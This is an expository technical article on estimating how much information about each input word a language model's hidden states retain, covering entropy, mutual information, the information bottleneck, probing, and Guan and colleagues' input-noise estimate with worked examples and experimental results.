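# Measuring which input words a language model's hidden states keep: mutual-information estimates and sufficient subsets

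## Hidden states, entropy and mutual information

A neural language model represents each input word as a vector, a list of numbers, and updates these vectors layer by layer until it produces a prediction. Some of the information that distinguishes one word from another can be lost in the process. Several methods try to measure how much information about each input word remains at a given layer, in bits or nats, the units of information theory. Some add noise to the input words until the vectors inside the model change, some add noise inside the network, and some estimate this information over a whole corpus. Other work looks for the smallest set of input words that is enough to produce the same output.

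### From words to a prediction

A model that labels film reviews as positive or negative might receive the sentence "It is very funny". It first looks up an embedding for each word, which is a vector x_i with K dimensions. K is 768 in one of the networks that Guan, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained for this task in *Towards a Deep and Unified Understanding of Deep Neural Models in NLP*, so the four words enter as 3,072 numbers. The first layer computes new vectors from the embeddings, and each later layer computes new vectors from the previous layer's. The vector or set of vectors that a layer computes is its hidden state, s. It is computed entirely from the input, so s = Φ(x), where x is all the embeddings laid end to end and Φ is every layer up to and including the one that computes s. A final step turns the last hidden state into probabilities, such as 0.97 for "positive". A chatbot's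 model works the same way, except that it gives a probability to every possible next word.

Architectures differ in how a layer combines the words:

- An LSTM (long short-term memory network) goes through the sentence one word at a time and updates a running vector, so that after "funny" the vector reflects all four words.
- A CNN (convolutional neural network) slides filters over short windows, such as "is very funny", and keeps the strongest responses.
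- A Transformer computes each position's new vector as a weighted mixture of the vectors at other positions, with weights that depend on the vectors themselves. BERT is a Transformer that its developers first trained on large amounts of text, partly by having it fill in missing words, before anyone adapted it to a task such as this one.

In all of them, information from different words soon mixes. After one Transformer layer, the vector at the position of "funny" also contains some information about "very", so we can no longer tell from that position alone how much information about "funny" the model has kept.

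### Entropy and mutual information in bits

Claude Shannon laid down the measure of uncertainty in 1948, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. If a variable X takes its values with probabilities p_1, …, p_n, its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p_i log p_i.

Entropy is measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if it is natural; one nat is about 1.44 bits. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and highest, at log n, when all n outcomes are equally likely. Suppose the last word of "It is very …" is equally likely to be "funny", "moving", "dull" or "sad". Then H(X) = log₂ 4 = 2 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the word. If the probabilities are instead ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛, the entropy falls to 1.75 bits.

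Now suppose the hidden state S registers only whether the word is praise ("funny", "moving") or complaint ("dull", "sad"). Someone who sees S still has two equally likely words to choose from. The uncertainty that remains, averaged over the possible hidden states, is the conditional entropy H(X|S), here 1 bit. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, give it a concrete reading: 2 to the power H(X|S) is the average number of inputs that share one code, in this case two. Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty:

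I(X;S) = H(X) − H(X|S) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

Guan and colleagues describe H(X|S) as the information that the hidden states discard. They also use H(X|s), the uncertainty that remains given one particular hidden state s. Shannon proved that knowing a second variable never raises uncertainty on average, but a single observation can raise it. For example, if "funny" has probability 0.9 and "dull" and "sad" have probability 0.05 each, H(X) is 0.57 bits. A hidden state that revealed only that the word is not "funny" would leave the other two equally likely, raising the uncertainty to 1 bit. H(X|s) can therefore be high for one sentence even if the hidden states are very informative over the corpus.

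### Continuous variables and the Kullback–Leibler divergence

Embeddings and hidden states take continuous values, so their entropy is an integral over a probability density, H(X) = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx, instead of a sum. Unlike the entropy of a discrete variable, it can be negative. A number spread evenly between 0 and 1 has an entropy of zero, and one spread evenly between 0 and ½ has an entropy of −1 bit. The result also depends on the units. Measuring a length in millimetres instead of metres raises its entropy by log₂ 1000, about 10 bits, even though the length is no more uncertain than before.

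A Gaussian with standard deviation σ has entropy log(σ√(2πe)), and K independent dimensions with the same σ have K times that. Doubling σ adds one bit per dimension, or 768 bits for a 768-dimensional embedding. No distribution with the same standard deviation has a higher entropy than the Gaussian.

Shannon pointed out that differences between continuous entropies do not depend on the coordinates. A change of units shifts H(X) and H(X|S) by the same amount, so their difference, I(X;S), does not change. I(X;S) is also never negative. A continuous conditional entropy without H(X) for comparison still has an arbitrary zero.

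The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, avoids the problem from the start by comparing two distributions over the same variable:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ p log(p/q),

with an integral in place of the sum for densities. It is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. In the example, the state "praise" changes the distribution over the four words from (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) to (½, ½, 0, 0), and the divergence of the second from the first is 1 bit. The order matters: with the roles of P and Q exchanged the divergence is infinite, because the distribution that now serves as Q gives no probability at all to "dull" and "sad".

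Mutual information is an average of KL divergences. *Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) uses this form for a hidden layer R and a noisy copy of it, Z, averaging the KL divergence of the distribution of Z given R from the overall distribution of Z across the values of R. The overall distribution is usually impossible to compute. If a Gaussian is used in its place, the error in the average is itself a KL divergence, which is never negative, so the resulting figure in bits is an upper bound on the mutual information.

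### Layers cannot add information about the input

The second layer of a network sees the sentence only through the first layer's hidden state. Anything an observer could infer about the words from S₂ the observer could also have inferred from S₁, by running the second layer on it. Hence

I(X;S₂) ≤ I(X;S₁),

which is the data-processing inequality. It applies to labels as well as to words. If Y is the correct label of a review, no hidden state has more information about Y than the review itself does. *Before the Choice* (2026), on how language models represent upcoming choices, draws the consequence for deterministic models: there is no point in looking for knowledge in the hidden states that the full input lacks, only in asking how the model organises and uses what the input already held.

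The inequality holds for complete hidden states, but not necessarily for the vector at one position. In a Transformer, that vector can gain information about a distant word from one layer to the next, because attention brings it in from other positions. The inequality also requires that each layer feed the next. The CNN that Guan and colleagues studied has four sets of filters, of different widths, that all work directly on the embeddings, so the inequality doesn't apply between them. Where the inequality does apply, any rise in an estimate of I(X;S) from one complete layer to the next comes from the estimator.

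A later layer can be as useful for the task as an earlier one even if it discards half of the information it receives, because it can arrange the rest so that a simple classifier can use it.

### The information bottleneck

Discarding information is sometimes the aim. Tishby and colleagues asked for a compressed version Z of an input X that keeps as much as possible of what X tells about a second variable Y, the one that matters. In the form now common in deep learning, the information bottleneck objective is

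max I(Y;Z) − β I(X;Z).

The first term increases with the information kept about Y, and the second subtracts β for every bit kept about X. In the running example, let Y be the review's label, which depends only on whether the word is praise or complaint. Three encodings compare as follows.

| What Z keeps | I(X;Z) | I(Y;Z) | Objective at β = 0.1 | Objective at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact word | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0.8 | −3 |
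| Praise or complaint | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.9 | −1 |
| Nothing | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 | 0 |

At β = 0, encoding the exact word and encoding only its coarse category score equally, because extra detail carries no penalty. For any β between 0 and 1, encoding the category scores higher. Above 1, the penalty for keeping a bit is larger than any benefit it can bring, so the best encoding keeps no information.

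The original paper defines the objective the other way round, minimizing I(X;Z) − βI(Y;Z), so β = 0 collapses everything to a single point and a large β preserves detail. The β of one form is the reciprocal of the other's, as *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020) explains. Both conventions are still in use, so a "high β" can have opposite meanings in two papers. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026), which applies the bottleneck to present-day large language models, uses the original convention.

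In *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (2016), Alemi, Fischer and colleagues showed the trade-off in a trained network. They used the maximising form on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. Their best network had an error of 1.13 per cent, compared with 1.38 per cent for the same kind of network without the bottleneck. The best results came with β between 0.001 and 0.01, where their upper bound on the information kept about each image was roughly 10 to 100 bits. The error rose sharply once β passed about 0.01. By then the network was keeping less than log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, about each image, which is too little to tell ten digits apart.

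### Contained, used, decisive

Mutual information between a word and a hidden state determines whether an ideal observer could learn anything about the word from the state. It does not determine whether later layers use that information, or whether changing the word would change the output. People often confuse these three questions.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that takes three digits i, j and k and computes three hidden units: i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output layer multiplies the middle unit by one and the other two by zero. For the input 2, 3, 4, the hidden units are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. The last unit contains k perfectly, but replacing its value with any other number leaves the output at 9. The output still depends on k through the middle unit, so changing the 4 in the input to 5 changes the output to 10.

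A model can also use a word that its output could do without. In "very funny and very charming", later layers may well draw on both adjectives, even though deleting either one leaves the label at "positive".

Most of the evidence on real models comes from probing. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's hidden states. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that training a probe amounts to estimating the mutual information between the hidden state and the property. A probe therefore gives evidence about what the state contains, though low accuracy can mean either that the information is absent or that the probe is too weak to extract it. Probing does not show whether the model uses the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, mentions "leftover"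 information from earlier processing that no later computation uses.

Two experiments that Belinkov reviews show that probes can predict properties that matter little to a model's task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, making it useless for the task, and found that probes could still learn to predict it from the hidden states. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from a language model's hidden states by repeatedly training a linear probe and projecting out what it had found. Removing a property that probes could easily predict did not always hurt the model much. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) states their conclusion more strongly, as no correlation between probing performance and a property's importance to the task.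 However, when Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for subject–verb agreement to adjust a model's hidden states, the model got better at examples that test agreement, so that probe had found something the model uses.

Removing information from a hidden state is a more direct test of whether the model uses it than probing is, but the test is imperfect. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) collects the two main objections from earlier work: the model may still be able to recover the information that the intervention was meant to erase, and the damage may come from losing related properties that were erased with it.

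### Attribution and the scale of gradients

Attribution methods score each input variable, such as a pixel or a word, for its relevance to a particular prediction. Guan and colleagues distinguish this estimate of a word's numerical contribution to the output from their own aim, which is to measure how much information about the word goes into a hidden state.

The simplest attribution score is based on a gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as the numbers in a word's embedding change slightly. The score is the average absolute value of the derivatives over the embedding's K dimensions. The same calculation works with a hidden state in place of the output, so one could run it at every layer to try to track how a word's influence changes.

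Gradients depend on the scale of the hidden states. Suppose a word is a single number x, and three layers have hidden states x, 100x and x because the second layer multiplies by 100 and the third divides by 100. The gradients with respect to the word are 1, 100 and 1. A heat map would show the middle layer in the darkest colour, although x can be reconstructed exactly from all three states. Guan and colleagues illustrate this problem with a gradient map in which the third layer of a network stands out only because its parameters have large absolute values. Scale matters less within one layer, where a common factor multiplies the scores of "funny" and "It" equally and doesn't change their order. But the raw gradients are not comparable between layers or between models.

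Mutual information does not have this fault, because multiplying a hidden state by 100 is reversible and reversible changes do not affect I(X;S). Guan and colleagues give this as their main reason for basing their measure on mutual information. The guarantee applies to the exact quantity, but an estimate based on how far the hidden state moves must still account for scale, since the distance between two hidden states also grows a hundredfold when a layer multiplies them by 100.

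## Adding noise to the input words until the hidden state changes

Guan and colleagues' input-noise estimate adds random noise to a word's embedding and runs the layers again. If the embedding has changed a great deal and the hidden state has barely moved, the hidden state can hold little information about that word. The method finds how much noise each word can take before the hidden state changes appreciably, and converts that amount into nats. In the paper's example sentence, "It is very funny!", "It" can take a lot of noise and "funny" only a little.

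### Coherency, generality and equitability

Guan and colleagues wanted their scores to have coherency and generality. Coherency means that a score has the same meaning at every position, at every layer and in every model, so that a researcher can say that layer 3 keeps less of "funny" than layer 2 does. Raw gradients lack coherency because they grow with a layer's parameters. Generality means that the definition does not depend on a particular architecture or task. Gradient scores need a differentiable network, and methods that reconstruct the input from the hidden state had mostly relied on operations such as upsampling, which suit images better than sentences.

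They chose mutual information because they took coherency to be a form of equitability, a statistical term that Reshef and colleagues introduced in 2011 for measures of dependence between two variables. An equitable measure gives similar scores to equally noisy relationships, whether the underlying curve is a line, a parabola or a sine wave. Reshef's group proposed a statistic called the maximal information coefficient (MIC) and argued from simulations that it was more equitable than mutual information.

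Kinney and Atwal (2013), in *Equitability, mutual information, and the maximal information coefficient*, proved that no useful measure can be equitable in the strict sense they took Reshef's group to intend. A measure is equitable in this sense if, when y = f(x) + η with noise η, its score depends only on R², the squared correlation between f(x) and y. But y = x + η can also be written as y = h(x) + μ for any invertible function h, with noise μ = x − h(x) + η. The same data then have two different values of R², so a measure that depended only on R² would have to give all data the same score.

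Kinney and Atwal proposed a different condition, self-equitability. If y depends on x only through f(x), a measure D should satisfy

D(x;y) = D(f(x);y).

Mutual information meets this condition because of the data-processing inequality. Since f(x) is computed from x, it cannot contain more information about y than x does. Since y depends on x only through f(x), x cannot contain more information about y than f(x) does, so the two amounts are equal. In the earlier example, the hidden state registers only whether the last word is praise or complaint, so it contains 1 bit of information about the word and also 1 bit about the word's category.

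The proposers of MIC disputed part of this, replying in *Theoretical Foundations of Equitability and the Maximal Information Coefficient* (2014) that they had only ever claimed approximate equitability. *An Empirical Study of Leading Measures of Dependence* (2015) found that the advantage of mutual information in Kinney and Atwal's simulations was limited to the setting they had tested, with 5,000 data points and one model of the noise. These objections do not affect the proof of self-equitability.

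The simulations are still relevant to the input-noise estimate, because they show that an estimator can lack a property that the exact quantity has. Reshef's group used 250 to 1,000 data points and an estimator that smoothed over six neighbouring points, and their estimates of mutual information varied strongly with the shape of the curve. Kinney and Atwal found that most of this variation disappeared with 5,000 points and a single neighbour. Guan and colleagues cite the theorem about exact mutual information, but they compute an approximation to one part of that quantity.

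### From a corpus to a single word

The definition begins with the whole corpus. For a given model and corpus, H(X) is a constant, so to obtain I(X;S) one needs only the discarded information, H(X|S). This is an average over hidden states:

H(X|S) = ∫ p(s) H(X|s) ds.

Each term H(X|s) belongs to one sentence. It measures how widely the probability p(x′|s) spreads over the inputs x′ that could have produced the hidden state s:

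H(X|s) = −∫ p(x′|s) log p(x′|s) dx′.

The entropy is lowest when no other input leads to the same hidden state. It rises as a layer discards more of the sentence, because more inputs then lead to that state.

To get a figure for each word, Guan and colleagues assume that the words are independent of one another given s. The probability of the sentence is then a product of word probabilities, its logarithm is a sum, and

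H(X|s) = Σ H(X_i|s).

They note that earlier attribution methods, such as LIME and SHAP, make a similar assumption. The assumption can fail badly when a layer combines words. Take four equally likely sentences: "It was good", "It was bad", "It wasn't good" and "It wasn't bad". Suppose the hidden state encodes only whether the verdict is favourable. If it is, the sentence is either "It was good" or "It wasn't bad", so 1 bit of uncertainty remains. But taken separately, the verb is still equally likely to be "was" or "wasn't", and the adjective "good" or "bad", so the word entropies add up to 2 bits. Judged by these word entropies, the hidden state has discarded everything about both words, although it has kept 1 of the 2 bits in the sentence.

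### Replacing an unknown distribution with known noise

Even for one word, nobody can write down p(x_i|s) for a real network, because the relation between embedding and hidden state passes through millions of parameters. Guan and colleagues replace it with a distribution that they choose themselves. They add Gaussian noise to each embedding,

x̃_i = x_i + ε_i, with ε_i ~ N(0, σ_i² I),

where σ_i is the standard deviation of the noise for word i, and I is the identity matrix, which means that all K dimensions of the embedding receive independent noise of the same size. The entropy of this distribution needs no estimation from samples. It is K times the entropy of a one-dimensional Gaussian:

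H(X̃_i|s) = (K/2) log(2πe) + K log σ_i.

The remaining task is to choose the σ_i so that the noise covers the inputs that lead to roughly the same hidden state. The first version of the loss, the quantity to minimise, is

E‖Φ(x̃) − s‖² − λ Σ H(X̃_i|s).

The first term is the average squared distance between the hidden states of the noisy and original sentences, and it increases with the noise. The second term subtracts the entropy of the noise, so minimizing it means adding as much noise as possible. The positive number λ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

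Guan and colleagues give a statistical reason for each term. The entropy term follows the maximum-entropy principle of choosing the most spread-out distribution compatible with what is known. The distance term corresponds to maximum likelihood if the probability of an input given s falls off with the squared distance between its hidden state and s, as in a Gaussian centred on s. They introduce this as a rough assumption in the paper's supplement.

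Substituting the formula for the entropy, dropping the constant and dividing by Kλ gives the loss that they minimise in practice:

L(σ) = Σ (−log σ_i) + (1/(Kλ)) E‖Φ(x̃) − s‖² / σ_S².

The new quantity σ_S² is the variance of the hidden state over a sample of inputs. Dividing by it scales the hidden state's movement by how much that state normally varies. A movement of 5 is large in a layer where the hidden states of different sentences typically differ by 2, but negligible in one where they differ by 500.

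The choice of noise limits what the method can detect. Suppose the hidden state is the sum of two words, s = x₁ + x₂. Adding any amount to x₁ and subtracting the same amount from x₂ leaves s unchanged, so infinitely many inputs give the same state. The method misses this loss and assigns both words a finite σ, because independent noise on x₁ and x₂ usually doesn't cancel. It also misses losses within a single embedding. If a layer reads one of a word's 768 dimensions and ignores the other 767, noise of equal size in every dimension must stay small enough for the one the layer reads.

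### The procedure, step by step

For one sentence and one layer, the calculation runs as follows.

1. Look up the embeddings x and compute the hidden state s = Φ(x). To compare whole layers, Guan and colleagues join the vectors at all positions into one long vector and use that as s.
2. Run a sample of other inputs through the same layers and compute the variance σ_S² of their hidden states.
3. Give every word a starting value of σ_i.
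4. Draw a vector δ_i of standard Gaussian noise for each word and set x̃_i = x_i + σ_i δ_i.
5. Compute Φ(x̃) and the loss, then adjust each σ_i in the direction that lowers the loss. The network's own parameters stay fixed.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with fresh noise until the σ_i settle.
7. Report σ_i, or convert it to nats with the entropy formula. A small value means that the hidden state is sensitive to the word.

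Because the noise in step 4 is written as σ_i δ_i, its random part δ_i does not depend on σ_i, so we can compute how the loss changes with σ_i. The usual form of step 5 needs derivatives through Φ, so in practice the estimator requires a differentiable network, as a gradient score does. The claim of generality therefore applies more to the definition of mutual information than to this way of approximating it.

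Guan and colleagues call σ_i the "change limit" of a word in the instructions released with their code. They ask the user to set a scale for the noise and recommend ten times the standard deviation of the embeddings.

### A linear layer worked by hand

For a linear layer the minimum of the loss has a simple formula, which follows directly from the definition above. Let J_i be the block of the layer's Jacobian, its matrix of derivatives, that belongs to word i, and let ‖J_i‖² be the sum of its squared entries. Independent noise moves the hidden state by an average squared distance of Σ σ_i²‖J_i‖², so the loss becomes

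L(σ) = Σ [−log σ_i + σ_i²‖J_i‖² / (Kλσ_S²)].

Setting the derivative with respect to σ_i to zero gives

σ_i² = Kλσ_S² / (2‖J_i‖²).

Suppose the input has two words, each represented by a single number (K = 1), and the hidden state is s = 2x₁ + 0.5x₂. If λ is chosen so that λσ_S² = 2, then σ₁ = 0.5 and σ₂ = 2. The entropies are 1.42 + log 0.5 = 0.73 nats for the first word and 1.42 + log 2 = 2.11 nats for the second. By this measure, the layer discards more of x₂, which has the smaller weight.

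The table adds two other layers, with the same λ and with inputs that are independent and equally variable.

| Hidden state | λσ_S² | σ₁ | σ₂ | Entropy for x₁ (nats) | Entropy for x₂ (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ + 0.5x₂ | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.73 | 2.11 |
| 20x₁ + 5x₂ | 200 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.73 | 2.11 |
| 2x₁ | 1.88 | 0.49 | unbounded | 0.70 | unbounded |

In the second row, every weight is ten times larger. The squared movement of the hidden state and σ_S² both grow a hundredfold, so the scores stay the same. This cancellation does not require the layer to be linear.

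In the third row, the hidden state does not depend on x₂, so adding noise to x₂ lowers the loss without raising the distance term, and σ₂ grows without limit. A program must either cap σ or stop after a fixed number of steps, and the value it reports for an unused word depends on the cap or the number of steps.

Microsoft's tutorial notebook, *Understand your NLP models*, runs the released code on a linear layer with five words of 256 dimensions each and weights of 10, 20, 5, −20 and −10. After 5,000 steps, the values of σ were 0.0032, 0.0016, 0.0063, 0.0016 and 0.0031. According to the formula, σ multiplied by the size of the weight should be the same for every word, and here the products are all between 0.031 and 0.032. In the sample output in Guan and colleagues' instructions, for the same layer and number of steps, the products range from 0.031 to 0.036, so σ can be off by more than ten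 per cent even in this simple problem.

In the tutorial, the method allows the noise on all five words together to move a coordinate of the hidden state by about 0.07. This is roughly a fifth of the coordinate's normal variation, since the tutorial's random inputs give each coordinate a standard deviation of about 0.32. The entropies are about −1,290 nats for the words with weights of 20 and −20 and −932 nats for the word with a weight of 5. They are negative because σ is so small, and only the differences between them can be interpreted.

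### How the score relates to a gradient

Inserting the optimal σ_i into the entropy formula gives, for a linear layer,

H(X̃_i|s) = constant − K log(‖J_i‖/σ_S).

The constant depends on K and λ but not on the word. Apart from this constant, the score is the negative logarithm of the ratio of the gradient's size to the hidden state's spread. Within one sentence, it ranks words exactly as the size of the gradient does. In the first row of the table, the gradients are 2 and 0.5, and the entropies differ by log 4, or 1.39 nats.

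Many layers respond almost linearly to a small amount of noise, and in those layers, most of the method's advantage over a raw gradient comes from dividing by σ_S. In the previous section's example, where the hidden states are x, 100x and x, dividing each gradient by the spread of its own hidden state makes all three equal, without any noise or optimisation. Guan and colleagues compared their method with the average absolute derivative but not with this normalised version.

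The noise estimate and the gradient score give different results when the layer is nonlinear within the range of the noise. Suppose s = max(0, x − 3), a form common in neural networks, and the input is x = 0. Small changes in x leave s at zero, so the gradient is zero and a gradient score marks the word as unused. With λσ_S² = 2 as before, the loss reaches its minimum at σ ≈ 2.72, where the noise has an entropy of 2.42 nats. Noise of that size pushes x above 3 about one time in seven, which changes the hidden state, so the noise estimate detects a dependence that the gradient at x = 0 misses.

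The amount of noise depends on λ. In the linear case, doubling λ multiplies every σ_i by √2 and adds (K/2) log 2 nats to each word's entropy, or 266 nats when K = 768. Comparisons between layers are therefore meaningful only at the same λ. Even at a fixed λ, the noise moves the hidden state more in longer sentences. Each word's noise adds Kλσ_S²/2 to the average squared movement, whatever the word's weight, so this average is four times as large for a sentence of 20 words as for a sentence of five.

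### Which comparisons the normalisation allows

Dividing by σ_S corrects only for a factor that multiplies the whole hidden state, whereas exact mutual information is unaffected by any reversible change to it. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, (x₁, x₂), and a later layer turns it into (x₁, 100x₂). Both layers keep all the information about the input. The two words have equal scores in the first layer, but in the second, if one variance is used for the whole vector, the score for x₁ is 4.6 nats higher than the score for x₂ because the gradients differ by a factor of 100. Normalising each coordinate by its own variance would fix this, but not if the layer also mixed the coordinates before stretching them.

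The scale of the input embeddings also affects comparisons between models. Suppose two models are identical except that one has embeddings ten times larger and a first layer that divides them by ten. Both compute the same thing, but the one with larger embeddings can take ten times as much noise, so its entropy is higher by K log 10 for every word. This difference cancels in mutual information because H(X) rises by the same amount. Guan and colleagues leave H(X) out as a constant, which is correct within one model but not between models with different embeddings. Their models also differed in K, with 768 embedding dimensions for the LSTM in one experiment and 256 for the Transformer in another. A fair comparison would at least divide each σ_i by the typical spread of that model's embeddings.

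Coherency therefore holds best between layers of one network, for the same sentence and the same λ, and least well between networks. Coherency also does not establish whether H(X̃_i|s) approximates the true conditional entropy when a layer is reversible and so loses no information.

### Separating a word from its attributes

Guan and colleagues also wanted to know which aspect of a word a layer uses. A layer might use the fact that "tragic" is a negative adjective without using anything that distinguishes it from other negative adjectives. They represent a concept c, such as "emotional adjective", by a set of words such as "happy", "sorrowful" and "sad", and define two quantities. A_i is the log-probability of the actual word's embedding given s, minus the average log-probability of random words. A_c is the same difference for the average word in the concept. The score is

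r_{i,c} = A_i − A_c,

which they interpret as the information about the word that remains after removing what it shares with the concept. A low value means that, as far as the hidden state is concerned, the word is nearly interchangeable with others in the concept.

The random words cancel in the subtraction. If the fitted Gaussian also supplies the probabilities here, as it does in the entropy, the score reduces to the average squared distance between the word's embedding and those of the concept's words, divided by 2σ_i². Then only σ_i changes from layer to layer. When more noise can be added to the word, σ_i is larger and r falls by the same proportion for every concept. In that case, a falling r would not be additional evidence that later layers concentrate on concepts.

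### Strict information discarding and reconstruction uncertainty

Quanshi Zhang of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the corresponding author of the 2019 paper, developed the same idea for image networks with other colleagues, using pixels in place of words. *Quantifying Layerwise Information Discarding of Neural Networks* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) defines two measures that capture different things about a pixel.

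The first, strict information discarding, is close to the input-noise estimate. It is the entropy of the largest Gaussian noise on the pixels that keeps the average squared change in the hidden state at a fixed level. They set that level differently in two ways. First, they measure the change against δ_f² instead of the variance over different inputs. δ_f² is the amount by which the hidden state moves when every pixel of the same image receives a small, fixed amount of noise. Second, they adjust λ separately for each layer until the change equals α times δ_f², with α = 1.5 in all their experiments. The size of the disturbance therefore does not depend on the number of inputs, whereas with a fixed λ it does.

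To check that their measure did not depend on the scale of the weights, they took VGG-16, an image network trained to identify bird species, and rescaled neighbouring layers in pairs, dividing the weights of one by four and multiplying those of the next by four. This left the network's output and their measure unchanged, but it changed scores based on gradients.

However, the new normalisation changes what the total measures. For a linear layer, a pixel's noise variance is a constant times the image's average squared gradient, divided by the pixel's own squared gradient. A pixel whose squared gradient is average therefore receives the same noise in every layer. The total over the image then depends only on how unevenly the layer responds to different pixels, and is lowest when all gradients are equal.

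Every pixel contributes to the output of a layer that adds up all the pixels, so this layer has the lowest possible strict discarding. But none of the pixels can be reconstructed from the sum, and Ma and colleagues use this example to explain why they need a second measure.

One of their results fits this reading. Networks they trained to reproduce an image had similar strict discarding to networks they trained only to classify it. If the measure captured how much of the image a layer retains, we would expect the networks trained to reproduce the image to discard less.

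The second measure, reconstruction uncertainty, describes how well the pixel can be recovered from the hidden state. Ma and colleagues train a second network, a decoder, to rebuild the image from the hidden state. They then add noise to the image, pass it through the layer and the decoder, and compute σ̂_i², the average squared difference between each rebuilt pixel and the original. The uncertainty is log σ̂_i + ½ log(2πe). As before, they choose the noise to maximize the total entropy while keeping the hidden state's movement at the fixed level.

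A decoder can restore a pixel that the layer has discarded, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. Text has the same kind of redundancy. A hidden state that had lost "Los" but kept "Angeles" would score high on strict discarding for "Los" and low on reconstruction uncertainty. Reconstruction uncertainty is closer to the ordinary meaning of information about a word, but it depends on how capable the decoder is, as a probe's accuracy does.

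Ma and colleagues warn against treating a high score as a defect, since a layer that discards irrelevant detail may be more robust to noise. They say their measures are related to the mutual information between input and hidden state, restricted to a small neighbourhood of one input. The conference version, *Quantification and Analysis of Layer-wise and Pixel-wise Information Discarding* (2022), keeps both measures.

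### Setting a limit on the change

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Knowledge Distillation by Quantifying the Knowledge*, write the problem with an explicit threshold. With f* as the hidden state of the original input, they look for

the largest H(X′) such that ‖f(x′) − f*‖² ≤ τ for every x′ in X′.

This condition makes the resolution explicit, since inputs count as equivalent if their hidden states lie within a distance of √τ. Gaussian noise cannot strictly satisfy it, because the noise occasionally takes very large values, which would exceed the limit in any direction to which the layer responds linearly. *Quantifying the Knowledge in a DNN to Explain Knowledge Distillation for Classification* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), a longer version of the same work, therefore minimises a loss of the earlier kind, which penalises the average change.

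They also give a reason for limiting movement in the hidden state. If the later layers amplify differences by at most a factor κ, known as a Lipschitz constant, then moving the hidden state by at most √τ changes the output by at most κ√τ. All the inputs within the limit therefore receive nearly the same prediction. But noise on a word can also move the hidden state a long way in directions that don't affect the output, and the method then gives that word a low entropy even though the prediction doesn't change.

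Cheng and colleagues use the entropies to count "visual concepts" in an image. They divide the image into a 16 × 16 grid, compute one entropy per cell, and take the average over the background as a baseline. A cell counts as a visual concept if its entropy is below the baseline by more than a margin b, which they set at 0.2 for most networks. At that setting, the cell's σ must be at least 18 per cent smaller than is typical for the background. Because the count uses only differences between entropies, it doesn't depend on the arbitrary zero of the entropy scale. The method does require someone to mark which part of the input is background, which is easier for a photograph of a bird than for a sentence.

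They used the count to study knowledge distillation, in which one network learns to imitate the hidden states of another. On photographs of birds, the imitating network averaged 43.8 such cells on the bird itself in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16, while a network of the same design trained only on labels averaged 22.5. For ResNet-152, a much deeper network, the averages were 44.8 and 45.6, respectively. Zhang and colleagues extended the comparison to sentiment classification and question answering, noting that the input unit can be a word's embedding instead of a patch of pixels.

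## What the input-noise estimate found in four kinds of language model

Guan and colleagues first tried the estimate on small networks they trained for the purpose, then compared BERT with a Transformer, an LSTM and a CNN. They published most of the results as saliency maps, which are grids with a column for each word and a row for each layer, model or moment in time. The shading shows σ, the amount of noise the word can take. The experiments date from 2019, and none of the networks is a large language model in today's sense.

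For comparison, they drew the same maps with four other methods. Two were gradient scores and a refinement of them, integrated gradients. The third, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), assigns a relevance score to any pair of neurons by working back through the layers. The fourth, which they call "perturbation", came from computer vision, and they applied it by treating the sentence as an image.

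### Reversing a string of letters

In the simplest experiment, a two-layer LSTM learned to reverse random strings of the letters a, b, c and d, with a test accuracy of 81.21 per cent. The network's encoder reads the string, and its decoder writes the answer one letter at a time, taking each letter as its next input. An attention mechanism lets the decoder draw on the encoder's hidden states.

Guan and colleagues computed σ for the last hidden layer after each new letter. In the row they discuss, the decoder has just received c and then b, so the next letter to write is a. The hidden state at that moment mainly encodes a, b and c from the encoder's input and c and b from the decoder's. In their explanation, the decoder uses its latest letters as a query to find the matching place in the original string, and the letters around that place supply the answer.

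String reversal is the only experiment where we know roughly what a correct map should look like, because a network cannot reverse a string without keeping track of its place. The estimate showed the expected pattern clearly. Gradient scores, integrated gradients and the perturbation method also showed it, though Guan and colleagues, judging by eye, found it less clear. Only LRP did not show it. The agreement among the other methods is not surprising, since all the rows come from one layer, where differences in scale distort raw gradients least.

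### Layers and weight penalties

Guan and colleagues next compared the layers of a four-layer LSTM in which each layer reads the sentence in both directions. They trained it on SST-2 (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank), a collection of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. In their map, information about the words decreases with each layer. The perturbation method gave a similar but much noisier picture, and the two gradient methods and LRP gave no coherent pattern across layers.

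The estimate therefore satisfies the data-processing inequality, which the raw gradients violated. But the inequality also allows information to stay constant from layer to layer, so satisfying it does not confirm that the network lost the information that the map shows as lost.

The researchers trained several copies of a three-layer Transformer on SST-2, each with a different weight penalty, which is a cost on large parameters added during training to stop a network from memorising its examples. With the strongest penalty (α = 1 × 10⁻⁴), the last hidden layer encoded only one word of the example sentence, "rare". At half that strength, it also encoded "charm". Neither network encoded "memorable", which matters just as much for the sentiment.

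Guan and colleagues conclude that a developer could see from the map that a penalty of 5 × 10⁻⁵ or more is too strong. They say the heavily penalised models were less accurate but don't give the accuracies. A developer would normally discover the problem by measuring accuracy on held-out sentences, and could then use the map to find a possible reason for it. Embedding size is unlikely to explain the missing words, because if the penalty also shrank the embeddings, each word could tolerate less noise and the network would appear to keep more.

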